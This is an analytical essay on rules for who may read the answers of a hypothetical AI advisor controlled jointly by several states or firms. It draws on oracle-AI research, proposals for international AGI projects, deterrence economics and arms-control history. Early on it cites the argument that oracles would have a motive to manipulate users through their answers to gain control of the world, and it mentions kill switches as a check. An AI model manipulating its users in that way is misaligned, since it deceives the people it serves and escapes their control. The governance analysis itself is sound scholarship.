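# Delayed, summarised, restricted and dispute-triggered disclosure of answers from a shared AI advisor

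## A shared AI advisor and the rules for who sees its answers

A shared AI advisor is a question-answering AI that several states or firms control together, under terms that forbid any of them to run it alone. Nobody has built one. The idea combines AI systems that only answer questions, which researchers have long discussed, with more recent proposals from several groups that countries build and govern very capable AI jointly. Combining the two raises the practical problem of who else gets to read the reply when one member asks the advisor a question. This problem has received little attention in either literature.

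If everyone reads everything, members cannot easily use the advisor to plot against each other, but they also cannot ask about their own weaknesses or trade secrets without revealing them. If only the asker reads the reply, members can keep their secrets but can also plot without being seen. Patent offices, courts and intelligence alliances already use rules that fall between these two, and evidence on how such rules work has to come from institutions like these.

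### Question-answering AI

Researchers usually call a system of this kind an "oracle". In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They concluded that confining a very intelligent machine in this way might make it safer than an unrestricted AI, but that the machine itself would remain potentially dangerous. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argued that most oracles would have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating users through the content of their answers.

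A disclosure rule mainly addresses the danger that the person asking might misuse the answers, which remains even if the machine is perfectly honest. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, separately lists the danger that people might misuse an oracle that works as intended.

An AI that only answers questions could still give its owner great power. Bostrom distinguishes such "oracles" from "genies", which carry out a command and then wait for another, and "sovereigns", which act on their own in pursuit of long-range aims. He holds that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately achieve. A genie would build a device, while an oracle can provide the blueprint and leave the asker to build it. Having to build it limits a person with a laptop much more than a state with a chemical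 industry and an army. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who want to halt this line of development altogether, write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that an aligned superintelligence might give its developer "unrivalled economic, military, or technological power". An advisor that only produces text would presumably deliver less of that power, and more slowly, but perhaps not much less to a well-equipped owner.

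The need for disclosure rules depends on what the advisor can answer. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, mentions a system that could safely report whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, but for which nobody can see a strategic use. Rivals could share such a system without arguing about disclosure. They would have reason to argue if the advisor could answer questions about chemistry, markets and other people's infrastructure.

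The number of readers can also affect whether an answer is true. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a share-price forecast. People who know the forecast will trade on it, and their trading may make it false or self-fulfilling. One remedy is the "counterfactual oracle" that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe, which chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it. It earns a reward only when nobody reads the answer, and a machine then compares the hidden answer with what happened. A forecast made this way is correct for a world without readers. It may stay roughly correct if one discreet person reads it, but publishing it to everybody may change the outcome. So for some questions, wider disclosure can make an answer less accurate even when nothing in it is secret.

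There is a decent argument that rivals could agree to build an oracle and own it jointly. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper, points out that groups with opposed values would each want a different autonomous AI, built to follow their own values, but would all want the same oracle, one that stays confined and answers accurately. Agreeing on the oracle would not settle what its owners will ask, however, and the same paper concedes in passing that they could use it in selfish or destructive ways.

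### Proposals for joint control

The most concrete plan for joint control is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite organisation on which it is modelled. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their place in the chip supply chain. Votes would depend on investment, with the United States holding 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up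 the trained system) or changing the fundamental aims given to the AI would need two-thirds of the vote and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought would also encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, so that no country could take the system for itself, and would give the leadership of every founder access to kill switches in the data centres.

Under Forethought's plan, members receive influence over decisions, the right to buy advanced chips and profits in proportion to their investment. Non-members in good standing, meaning countries that have neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member, receive a smaller share of the profits and may buy access to the models the project chooses to make available. The project owns the intellectual property in its work, including the models. The plan does not cover whether a member may ask a question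 in private, whether the other members may see it, or who keeps the log.

The draft treaty suggests who would decide who reads the advisor's answers. It lists nine kinds of major decision, and a rule on who reads answers is not among them, unless it counts as part of deploying a model. Decisions not on the list are made by simple majority, so on that reading the United States, with 52 per cent of the vote, could write the disclosure rule alone. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, so the gap is probably an oversight. But the plan also includes a commitment not to use the AI to violate any country's sovereignty, and it is hard to see how other countries would check that without some view of what members had asked.

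Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, come closer to a rule on outputs. They propose a single facility with a monopoly on advanced AI, backed by a worldwide moratorium on building it elsewhere. They expect its first outputs to be scientific breakthroughs, such as medical ones, which would be shared equitably with all members once someone had verified that they posed no safety risk. They see little reason to ration this information because it costs almost nothing to share. By contrast, the facility would vet research methods before sharing them, even with researchers from signatory countries. Its scientists' work would be compartmentalised, and few would take part in the most advanced research. However, the proposal is for a common research programme in which members do not ask private questions, so the problem of other members reading the answers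 does not arise.

A looser family of proposals is called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the term for an international scientific megaproject and leaves open several strategies for spreading access to its model. *Building CERN for AI*, from the European think tank CFG, would leave ultimate control with the member countries. These would at first be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, with partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. It suggests tiers of membership so that the body could grow while protecting sensitive technology. Both plans deal with sharing or protecting the model and the technology around it.

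The older debate about openness also focuses on how developers build AI, rather than on the replies a finished system gives to a paying member. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and found its short-term effects mostly beneficial and its later ones complex.

Recent public demands are more modest than any of these plans. In October 2026, around 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for AI with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relayed a Reuters story. Their proposal also involves delayed disclosure, since they want the registry made public "eventually".

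### Full publication and full confidentiality

Under full publication, every answer goes immediately to all members or to the public. The best argument for this rule is that it deters harmful requests. If a member asks the advisor for a plan to harm another member, the victim reads it the same day and can take steps against it, so most such requests would presumably never be made. The rule's deterrent value depends on the potential gains and losses and the chance of a response. A second advantage is that nobody has to judge which answers are sensitive.

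Under full confidentiality, only the asker sees the answer. One argument for this rule is that the advisor can give good advice only if the asker is willing to share the relevant information. A government that wants to know how its hospitals would cope with a cyberattack, for example, has to describe their computer systems. If nine other members will read the answer, the government would be sensible not to ask, or to ask a private system outside the consortium, which would defeat much of the purpose of joint control. Confidentiality also limits how many members learn dangerous information. An answer that shows how to exploit a flaw in widely used equipment is less harmful with one reader than with ten, though it may still do a lot of harm with one.

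### Four rules in between

A hybrid rule is any rule between full publication and full confidentiality. Four kinds are worth distinguishing, although a consortium could combine them, for instance by releasing a short notice immediately and the full text five years later.

- An **embargo** keeps an answer confidential for a fixed period, after which the consortium publishes it.
- A **summary** is a shorter or less specific text that the consortium publishes in place of the answer. Redaction does a similar job by removing marked passages from an answer and publishing the rest.
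- A **compartment** is a named group of members who may see an answer that the others may not.
- Under **dispute-triggered disclosure** an answer stays confidential unless a member lodges a complaint that meets a set standard. Only then does the consortium release it.

Delayed, summarised, restricted and dispute-triggered disclosure all require a record of the exchange, stored where the asker cannot alter or delete it, whereas full confidentiality can work without one.

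### Ten members and three requests

A hypothetical consortium has ten members, some states and some large firms. They trade with one another, compete in several industries, and do not all trust each other. Any member may question the advisor, which answers accurately, and the consortium's staff keep the record. Three requests come in.

- **Request A:** a member asks for a cheaper battery chemistry.
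- **Request B:** a member asks for the weak points of its own power grid.
- **Request C:** a member asks for a way to gain a hidden hold over another member's supply of a critical input, say the refined graphite that its factories depend on.

For request A, a good rule would give the asker a head start and then share the chemistry with everyone. The asker has probably put its own laboratory results into the question, and it will stop asking if it gains nothing by doing so. But if the answer is never released, nine members are helping to pay for an advisor whose best results they will not see. If the answer is only delayed, they lose some sales but little else.

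No other member should see the answer to request B, at least until the asker has repaired the faults, which takes years for a power grid. This secrecy harms nobody unless other members run the same equipment. In that case the answer also describes their weak points, and they have a fair claim to some warning.

Ideally, nobody sends request C. If someone does, the target should learn of it while it can still sign another supplier or build up a stock. A one-line notice that a fellow member has been asking about its graphite would be enough, whereas the full answer would be of very little use if it arrived after the asker had bought the refineries. Publishing the full answer would also give the same plan to the eight members who had not thought of it, which is a reason to withhold it.

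Full publication is therefore ruinous for B and too early for A. It handles C well, except that it teaches bystanders the method. Full confidentiality suits B, but it does nothing to stop C and permanently keeps the battery from the other nine members.

The advisor should refuse request C when it can recognise it. But a member with bad intentions can instead ask which companies refine graphite, which of them are short of cash, and which of their customers hold small stocks, and each of those questions is ordinary market research. Request B also becomes an attack plan if the asker submits a neighbour's grid as its own. Disclosure matters for the requests the advisor does not refuse, and the people applying the disclosure rule will often be unsure which kind of request they are dealing with.

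They will also have to decide what to do with the questions, which can be as revealing as the answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that a very intelligent system could deduce a great deal from any question, and that its users could not tell how much they had given away. Analysts in a rival ministry would be less capable, but they would have the shared advisor to help them. From request A they would learn which chemistry the asker is betting on. From request B they would learn that the asker fears for its grid, and probably which part. With request C, the question is nearly all the target needs, so the consortium could publish the question, withhold the answer, and get most of the deterrence without spreading the method. Doing the same with request B would cause much of the damage of full publication. Leaving out the asker's name gives only limited protection, because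 a question about one country's substations identifies the country. Even without seeing the questions, the other nine members would learn something from the fact that a state sent the advisor forty of them in the week after a blackout.

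## What openness deters and when it works

Openness can deter request C, the hidden hold over another member's graphite, because that scheme depends on secrecy. It does much less to deter a plan that would succeed even if other members knew about it. For example, a member rich enough to outbuild its neighbour's navy can ask for ship designs and let the neighbour read them.

Publishing an answer is not enough to deter even a scheme that needs secrecy. Someone has to read the answer and recognise the harm while there is still time to act, and that reader must be able and willing to respond in a way that hurts the asker. The asker must also expect this beforehand, because a penalty they did not foresee could not have deterred them.

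### Readers who notice and can respond

Some of the best evidence that publicity deters comes from American workplaces. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety inspectorate, began issuing press releases about employers that had broken its rules. It did so only when the penalty passed a cutoff, so Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, could separate the effect of the publicity from that of the violation. Other workplaces improved their compliance after a press release, and OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), violations fell by 73 per cent at other companies within about three miles.

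The press releases were more effective when local newspapers covered them, and employers improved only where unions were strong. Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from their workers. This finding is good support for the premise that readers must be able to respond.

The comparison with a shared advisor makes openness look more effective than it would be, though, because an OSHA press release reports a violation that an inspector has already found and penalised. A consortium that publishes every answer leaves its members to find the harmful ones among perhaps thousands of harmless ones, and a careful asker will have split request C into innocent-looking questions. Members would presumably have their own AI systems read the log, but those systems might still miss a plot.

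Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, worried about what happens after a violation is detected. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) examined how likely it is that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to come out ahead anyway. He developed the point in a 1961 article, which Roberts (2001) reassessed in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé distinguished responses that only restore the earlier military balance from those that leave the violator worse off than if he had complied. He described the first kind as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because the violator gains if he isn't caught and loses nothing if he is.

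If the target reads request C and signs another graphite supplier, the asker loses its scheme but is no worse off than if it had never asked. To deter the next attempt, somebody has to impose a further penalty, such as suspending the asker's access to the advisor or cancelling a contract it values. Such penalties usually hurt the party that imposes them too. Iklé thought injured states would often forgo punishing a past violation to protect long-term policies that seemed more promising.

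Members that the scheme does not threaten have even less reason to act. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and that East Asian states showed little interest in doing the same with Iraq. The eight bystanders to request C would probably express concern but keep trading.

Members may also disbelieve the evidence. In the "Yellow Rain" allegations, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but it failed to convince many of its own allies. A published log has an advantage here because every member reads the same text and doesn't have to trust another member's intelligence. Members could still disagree about what the asker meant to do with the answer.

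### Certainty, severity and delay

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. He assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. The expected value of an offence to the offender is

p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, and Y is the income from the offence. U is a utility function, which measures how much the offender values each amount of money and so captures his attitude to risk.

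Raising either the certainty of punishment, p, or its severity, f, makes an offence less attractive. If offenders care only about the average outcome, a ten per cent rise in p has the same effect as a ten per cent rise in f. Offenders who like risk respond more to p, and those who dislike it respond more to f. Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly think certainty matters more than severity, which in his model implies that criminals like risk. He cites estimates from American data on seven felonies that suggest the same. It is not known whether governments and large firms respond in this way.

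Catching offenders requires police and courts, so a state can save money by catching fewer and punishing them more harshly. But Becker mentions that judges and juries may then be unwilling to convict. A consortium would also be tempted to rely on harsh penalties, since announcing one takes less work than reading thousands of answers, but few members would vote to expel a major power over some questions about graphite. A milder penalty may be enough. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, whom the Death Penalty Information Center quotes, holds that the consequences of being caught "need not be draconian, just sufficiently costly".

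Becker's formula has no term for delay, and researchers know much less about delay than about the probability and severity of punishment. Dušek and Traxler (2024, *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*) surveyed economists and criminologists who publish on crime. Of those surveyed, 48 per cent thought swift punishment played a major role in deterrence, while 35 per cent knew of no evidence on the matter.

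They then tested it with speed cameras in Říčany, a Czech town near Prague. Administrative problems when the system launched had delayed some tickets by up to three months. Later the researchers had the town's software randomise the order in which officials processed tickets, so that some went out within four days and others typically after two to four weeks. Drivers who received a ticket became 34 to 44 per cent less likely to speed, and the change lasted. Late tickets worked about as well as prompt ones, which the surveyed experts had not expected. But when a ticket went out four or more weeks late, the share of fines that drivers paid on time fell by 7 to 9 per cent, perhaps because drivers took the delay as a sign that the authority was slow to act.

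*Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (2020), a laboratory experiment, varied both when people learned whether they would be punished and when the punishment arrived. It found that deterrence did not simply decline with delay. According to Dušek and Traxler's summary, immediate punishment and the most delayed punishment deterred equally well.

A consortium should not conclude from the Czech study that it can delay disclosure without weakening deterrence. The study measured how drivers reacted after a ticket arrived, not whether people offend more when they know in advance that any penalty will come late. Even in Říčany, drivers went on speeding until the ticket reached them, so prompt tickets improved behaviour sooner. Delay could do more harm in a consortium, because a member could gain far more from a few extra months of hidden control over a rival's graphite than a driver gains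 from a few extra weeks of speeding.

### A simple model

The following illustrative model combines these considerations for a member that is thinking of sending a harmful request. Its numbers are invented and in arbitrary units.

- **g** is what the advantage earns the asker each month while it stays hidden.
- **S** is what exposure costs the asker, if somebody responds.
- **q** is the chance that disclosure reaches someone who recognises the harm and responds.
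- **T** is the delay before disclosure, in months.
- **d** is the monthly discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit that arrives a month from now.

Disclosure deters the request when

q·d^T·S > g(1 − d^T)/(1 − d) + (1 − q)·d^T·g/(1 − d)

The left side is the expected loss from exposure. The asker suffers S with probability q, discounted by d^T because it arrives T months later. On the right, g(1 − d^T)/(1 − d) is the discounted sum of monthly earnings during the delay, when nobody else knows about the scheme. The last term covers the case, with probability 1 − q, where disclosure comes and nobody recognises the harm or responds. The asker then goes on earning g a month indefinitely, which is worth g/(1 − d) at the date of disclosure.

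If g = 2, S = 40, q = 0.9 and d = 0.98, an advantage that lasts forever is worth 2/0.02 = 100. With immediate publication, T is zero, so the member has no time to earn anything in secret. The expected loss is 0.9 × 40 = 36 and the expected gain is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the member does not send the request. With permanent secrecy, the expected loss is zero and the expected gain is 100, so the member sends it.

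The condition has a shorter form. If V stands for g/(1 − d), the value of an advantage that lasts for ever, some rearranging gives

q·d^T > V/(V + S)

With the values above, the right side is 100/140, or about 0.71, so immediate publication deters only if q, the chance of an effective response, is higher than that. Suppose an effective response requires four independent steps (reading the answer, recognising the harm, being able to respond and choosing to respond) and each succeeds nine times in ten. Then q is only about 0.66, and the member sends the request even though everyone can read the answer the same day. To reach q = 0.9, each step would have to succeed more than 97 times in 100.

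The probability of exposure also matters more in this model than the probability of conviction does in Becker's formula. Becker's offender keeps the income from the crime even if convicted, whereas exposure here ends the asker's advantage. Starting from immediate publication, a ten per cent increase in S raises the expected penalty from 36 to 39.6 and leaves the expected gain at 10. A ten per cent increase in q raises the expected penalty by the same amount and also cuts the expected gain from 10 to 1. This holds for a risk-neutral asker.

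Iklé's free bet corresponds to S = 0. The asker then expects to gain 10 and lose nothing, so it sends the request despite full and immediate publication. But at q = 0.9 and no delay, an S above about 11 is enough to prevent the request. That is less than six months of the advantage, which fits Nagin's view that a penalty need only be large enough to deter.

Delay weakens deterrence mainly by letting the asker keep the advantage for longer. A year's delay lowers the expected loss from exposure by about 8 and raises the expected gain by about 19.

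The weakest of the invented values is probably d. At 0.98 a month, the asker values a gain a year away at only 78 per cent of a gain today, which is impatient for a government with long-term plans. If d is 0.995, the value of a permanent advantage rises from 100 to 400. A one-in-ten chance of keeping it is then worth 40, slightly more than the expected penalty of 36, so immediate publication no longer deters. But few secrets last for ever, and any chance that the scheme is exposed some other way or stops producing gains would lower these values. The model is more useful for showing what deterrence depends on than for predicting whether a particular member would be deterred.

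### What the model leaves out

A low q covers readers who mistake harmful answers for harmless ones, but the model has no term for the reverse mistake, such as a nervous neighbour taking a member's innocent question about graphite for a plot. With S = 40, a one-in-twenty chance of such a mistake lowers an honest asker's expected payoff by 2 units, so it will not ask any question worth less than 2 units to it. A harsher penalty therefore deters honest members as well as plotters. Becker notes a similar gap in his own formula, which could be extended to include arrests and trials that do not end in a conviction.

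The model also assumes that retaliation follows once somebody decides to respond. Iklé warned that a state will not be deterred if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. A small member that sells most of its exports to the asker may understand request C perfectly and still do nothing, so its q is close to zero. A large member reading the same log might have a q close to one. The same publication rule could therefore protect strong members well but weak members hardly at all, unless the consortium itself commits to a penalty.

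The model also keeps q constant as T changes, although a response that is easy in the first week may be impossible once the asker owns the refineries. Openness can also deter a member from asking the shared advisor without deterring its plan, because the member can ask a private system instead. Openness then hinders the plan only to the extent that the private system is worse than the shared advisor.

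### When exposure weakens a rule

Carnegie and Carson (2018) argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing a violation can weaken the rule against it, contrary to the assumption made so far that exposure strengthens the rule at least a little. They describe two ways this can happen. In what they call the pessimism mechanism, states learn that violations are more common than they had thought, and conclude that breaking the rule would damage their reputation less than they had feared. In the threat mechanism, a state learns that a particular neighbour has endangered it by breaking the rule, and breaks the rule too in self-defence.

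In one model with three states, one state may break a rule, a second enforces the rule and sees whether it is broken, and the third learns of a violation only if the enforcer publishes it. The enforcer publishes if publicity and pressure would make the violator stop, or if the third state would obey the rule regardless. It hides the violation only when the violator will not back down and the news would provoke the third state into a violation it would not otherwise commit.

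Carnegie and Carson test this on thirteen cases of states pursuing nuclear weapons, using declassified American documents. The United States hid what it knew in five: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In all five, officials thought the programme was hard to reverse and feared that others would follow. By 1969 they had concluded that Israel possessed a weapon and would not give it up. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". The administration settled for an unannounced Israeli arsenal, hoping that enough doubt would remain to keep Arab states and others from seeking their own.

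American officials did disclose what they knew about South Korea's nuclear programme. They again feared a reaction from the country's neighbours, but they had enough leverage to stop the programme. They alerted nuclear suppliers and leaked the story to newspapers, and Seoul suspended the programme in December 1976. The Americans had little leverage over Brazil, but they did not expect Argentina to respond by building a bomb, so they did not hide what they knew.

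The documents are good evidence of what American officials believed and weaker evidence that they were right. Nobody can observe how many states would have sought weapons if Washington had announced Israel's arsenal in 1969. In the workplaces Johnson studied, publicity about one employer's violations reduced violations by others. The news may have made some employers think that everyone broke the rules, but any such effect was outweighed. However, one employer's unguarded saw does not endanger the employer next door, so Johnson's result provides little evidence about the threat mechanism.

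Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that an enforcer that can hide violations cannot credibly promise to reveal them all, so other states may suspect hidden violations even where none exist and arm against them. Hidden violations may also come to light. After the 1991 Gulf War, the international community discovered how far Iraq's nuclear programme had progressed. Carnegie and Carson find it plausible that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, was later strengthened partly in reaction to American concealment. They suggest that a monitor with less discretion may help. Under full publication, nobody can choose what to withhold, so if a question is not in the log, no member has asked it.

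The pessimism mechanism also works only when publicity reveals that violations are more common than states believed. Carnegie and Carson note that publicising violations changes nothing if states already assume that they are common. Members who have read every answer since the advisor's first day never come to underestimate how common violations are. They would also usually learn of a harmful request much earlier than the United States learned of Israel's bomb, when the asker has a plan but has not yet spent money on it. The asker loses little by backing down at that stage, and Carnegie and Carson's own model favours publicity in that situation.

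Their threat mechanism is harder to answer. Announcing that Israel had a bomb would have given Egypt a reason to build one without telling it how. Publishing the answer to request C would give members both a reason to worry and the method. The target might respond by asking the advisor for a hold over the asker's copper. In the simple model, this counts as a successful response because it hurts the asker, but for the consortium it is a second violation. Members would be less likely to retaliate in kind if they had a quicker lawful remedy, such as a vote within days to suspend the asker's access.

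## What members have reason to keep secret

Honest members also lose something when others read their answers, and how long the loss lasts depends on what the answer contains. A commercial secret usually matters until rivals catch up, a security weakness until somebody repairs it, and a plan as long as its owner still means to carry it out.

### How long a secret stays sensitive

*Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020), a book on how international organisations handle sensitive information, discusses commercial secrets including recipes, formulas, customer lists and production costs. A formula is worth hiding until rivals work it out or find a better one, which they usually do in time, though nobody can predict when. A product launch can speed this up, because rivals can then buy the battery from request A and take it apart. Production costs become outdated as prices and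 machinery change, so a ten-year-old cost sheet would help a competitor very little.

A security weakness stays dangerous to disclose until it is fixed, however long that takes. In the early 1930s Britain opposed international inspection of its armed forces, partly because inspectors would have seen how little it had. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, cite a 1932 memorandum in which the Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that Britain could accept this only while other countries did not know. Disclosure would have been safe once Britain had refilled the stocks, but a ten-year delay would not have helped if they were still low.

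The weak points in request B are similar, but some cannot be repaired. A country that gets most of its power from one dam cannot move the dam, and an answer that describes how to breach it will be dangerous for as long as the dam stands.

Plans and intentions stop being sensitive once their owner has carried them out or dropped them. A member's lowest acceptable price in a trade negotiation is very useful to the other side the day before they sign and much less useful the day after, unless the two expect to negotiate again. This creates a problem for request C, because the plan stays sensitive until the asker owns the refineries and the target can no longer respond. A rule that kept every plan confidential until it was carried out or dropped would give an asker like this all the secrecy it needed.

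One answer can also contain secrets that need to be kept for different lengths of time. When the United States publicised its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, it revealed something about how it had found them. Carnegie and Carson quote a complaint in an American intelligence memorandum from the following year that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". The missiles soon left Cuba, but the United States still needed its methods. A member's question could also reveal that member's methods, for example if it relies on a fact that could only have come from an intercepted phone call.

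### Why a claim of secrecy proves little

The member that sends request B will ask the consortium to keep the answer confidential because disclosure would endanger its security. The member that sends request C can give the same reason, and in a sense it will be true.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to his Special Security Office. Senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq had in fact suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was protecting himself. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

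Trade disputes produce the same confusion. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of unfairly subsidising its aircraft industry. According to Carnegie and Carson, the Canadian government had a lot of information that could have helped clear its name, but it withheld much of this and so looked guiltier.

A consortium could learn little from a member's claim to need secrecy. Suppose, for illustration, that of every hundred requests about critical infrastructure, 99 are honest and one is part of a plot. The plotter always claims secrecy, and so do 95 per cent of honest askers. A claim then raises the chance of a plot from 1 per cent to about 1.05 per cent. If the consortium treated claims as suspicious, almost everyone it accused would be honest, but if it accepted every claim, it would keep every plotter's request secret. Someone other than the asker has to judge the claim using other evidence, such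 as whether the asker owns the grid it describes.

### Why organisations that keep secrets receive more of them

Carnegie and Carson's book is about information that helps show whether a state has broken an international rule. Sharing it can bring what they call an incrimination benefit, such as getting a rival punished or a friend cleared. It can also bring adaptation costs, when others change their behaviour in ways that hurt the state that disclosed it. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, for example, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian forces went back to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. A state that expects both the benefit and the costs faces a "disclosure dilemma", and Carnegie and Carson argue that it will typically stay silent.

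The proposed remedy is a "confidentiality system". A state or firm gives its evidence only to an international organisation, which checks it and publishes a conclusion without the sensitive details. States and firms should then share evidence they would otherwise hide, provided the organisation has a reputation for not leaking.

In the chapter *Sensitive Information in Global Governance* (2020), Carnegie and Carson report that almost half of a sample of 106 international organisations have some process for handling sensitive information. The International Monetary Fund, for instance, sorts highly sensitive banking documents into three levels of secrecy. These data show that governments often want confidentiality, but they do not show that it works.

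The evidence that confidentiality systems work comes mainly from four case studies, on war crimes, trade, nuclear weapons and foreign investment. Each compares how well an organisation enforced its rules before and after it gained or lost such a system. The United States helped set up the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia but at first refused to give it intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities. After the tribunal promised to protect confidential information and held more closed hearings, American officials supplied evidence that helped it indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević.

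In their chapter *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), Carnegie and Carson find that after the International Atomic Energy Agency improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The theory predicts the increase in sharing, but the discovery of Iraq's secret programme had prompted the reforms, and it presumably made governments keener to share even without them. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to secrecy, since states give up nuclear projects for many reasons.

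Confidentiality also gives influence to whoever has the most secrets to share. The United States gives the agency more intelligence than anyone else does. A review of the book, Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021), summarises the result as closer scrutiny of countries that are not American allies, such as Iran, than of allies such as Pakistan.

The governments in these cases wanted somebody else punished, whereas a member of the consortium wants advice. Both will hold information back if they expect it to spread, so, as the theory predicts for governments, members will probably include more information in their questions if the consortium can keep them confidential. The theory also gives the consortium grounds for rejecting some requests for secrecy. Carnegie and Carson note that disclosure does a state little harm if others already know the secret or cannot use it. A member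 would have a weak case for keeping secret a fault that its equipment supplier has already announced.

### When monitoring exposes too much

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons, when an agreement would save both sides a great deal of money. They argue that inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help an attacker. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but this alone doesn't explain why states don't remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, as they could.

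Their model has an inspected state, which may arm in secret, and an inspecting state, which may respond by going to war or arming itself. In each period, an attempt to arm costs the inspected state k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the inspecting state detects it with probability τ, which rises with its inspectors' access. In slightly simplified notation, an agreement can deter secret cheating if

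δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]·R ≥ δλ·G − k

Here δ is the discount factor for one period, R is what the two states save by avoiding arming and conflict, and G is how much better off the inspected state would be with its new weapons than if it were caught and punished. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the largest reward the inspecting state could withdraw, multiplied by the chance that cheating is discovered, either because the inspecting state detects a failed attempt or because an attempt succeeds and the weapons become known.

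This sets a minimum level of openness. With invented values of R = 10, λ = 0.1, k = 1 and δ = 0.99, a G of 30 requires a detection chance of about 11 per cent per period. If G doubles to 60, the required chance rises to about 44 per cent.

An agreement can also give inspectors too much access. The more they learn, the more attractive an attack becomes, and beyond some level of access the inspecting state would rather use the information than keep to the agreement. To keep to it, the inspecting state must get at least as much as it could by attacking, and the inspected state at least as much as it could by expelling the inspectors and arming. If those two amounts add up to more than the states have to share, no division can satisfy both.

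No agreement is possible when the minimum level of monitoring needed is higher than the maximum the inspected state can accept, and the inspecting state's own intelligence cannot verify compliance without inspections. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, some level of monitoring would always make an agreement possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

The history of arms control fits this quite well. Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily see. They reached no agreement on armies or aircraft, where limits would have required inspectors. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round of talks, which ran from 1985 to 1987 and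 led to a treaty, it proposed access to only one production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles.

The missile talks are the most useful case, because the same two states failed to agree under one inspection scheme and succeeded under another. But the Soviet Union also had new leaders by then, who had decided that their generals were exaggerating the danger from inspections, so the new scheme may explain only part of the success. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows how important their cases are, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

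The trade-off is most severe where a state keeps its other secrets in the same place as what inspectors need to see. Iraq's Special Security Office both hid weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not examine one activity without learning about the other. A log of questions has a similar problem, since it contains both the entries that would show whether a member is plotting and the entries about its power grid. But log entries should be easier to separate than activities in a building, which gives a consortium more options than the inspectors had.

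One of those options is a third party that sees everything and reports only whether a state has complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle avoid the trade-off. But both sides would have to trust the third party to report violations and keep spies out, and the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq.

### What secrecy costs everyone else

Secrecy also harms people who never see the secret. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, measured some of this harm using American patents from the Second World War. In July 1940 Congress authorised the Patent Office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret, and those who disobeyed risked two years in prison. By mid-June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 orders, on inventions ranging from radar to synthetic rubber. They covered roughly one in 25 patent applications during the war.

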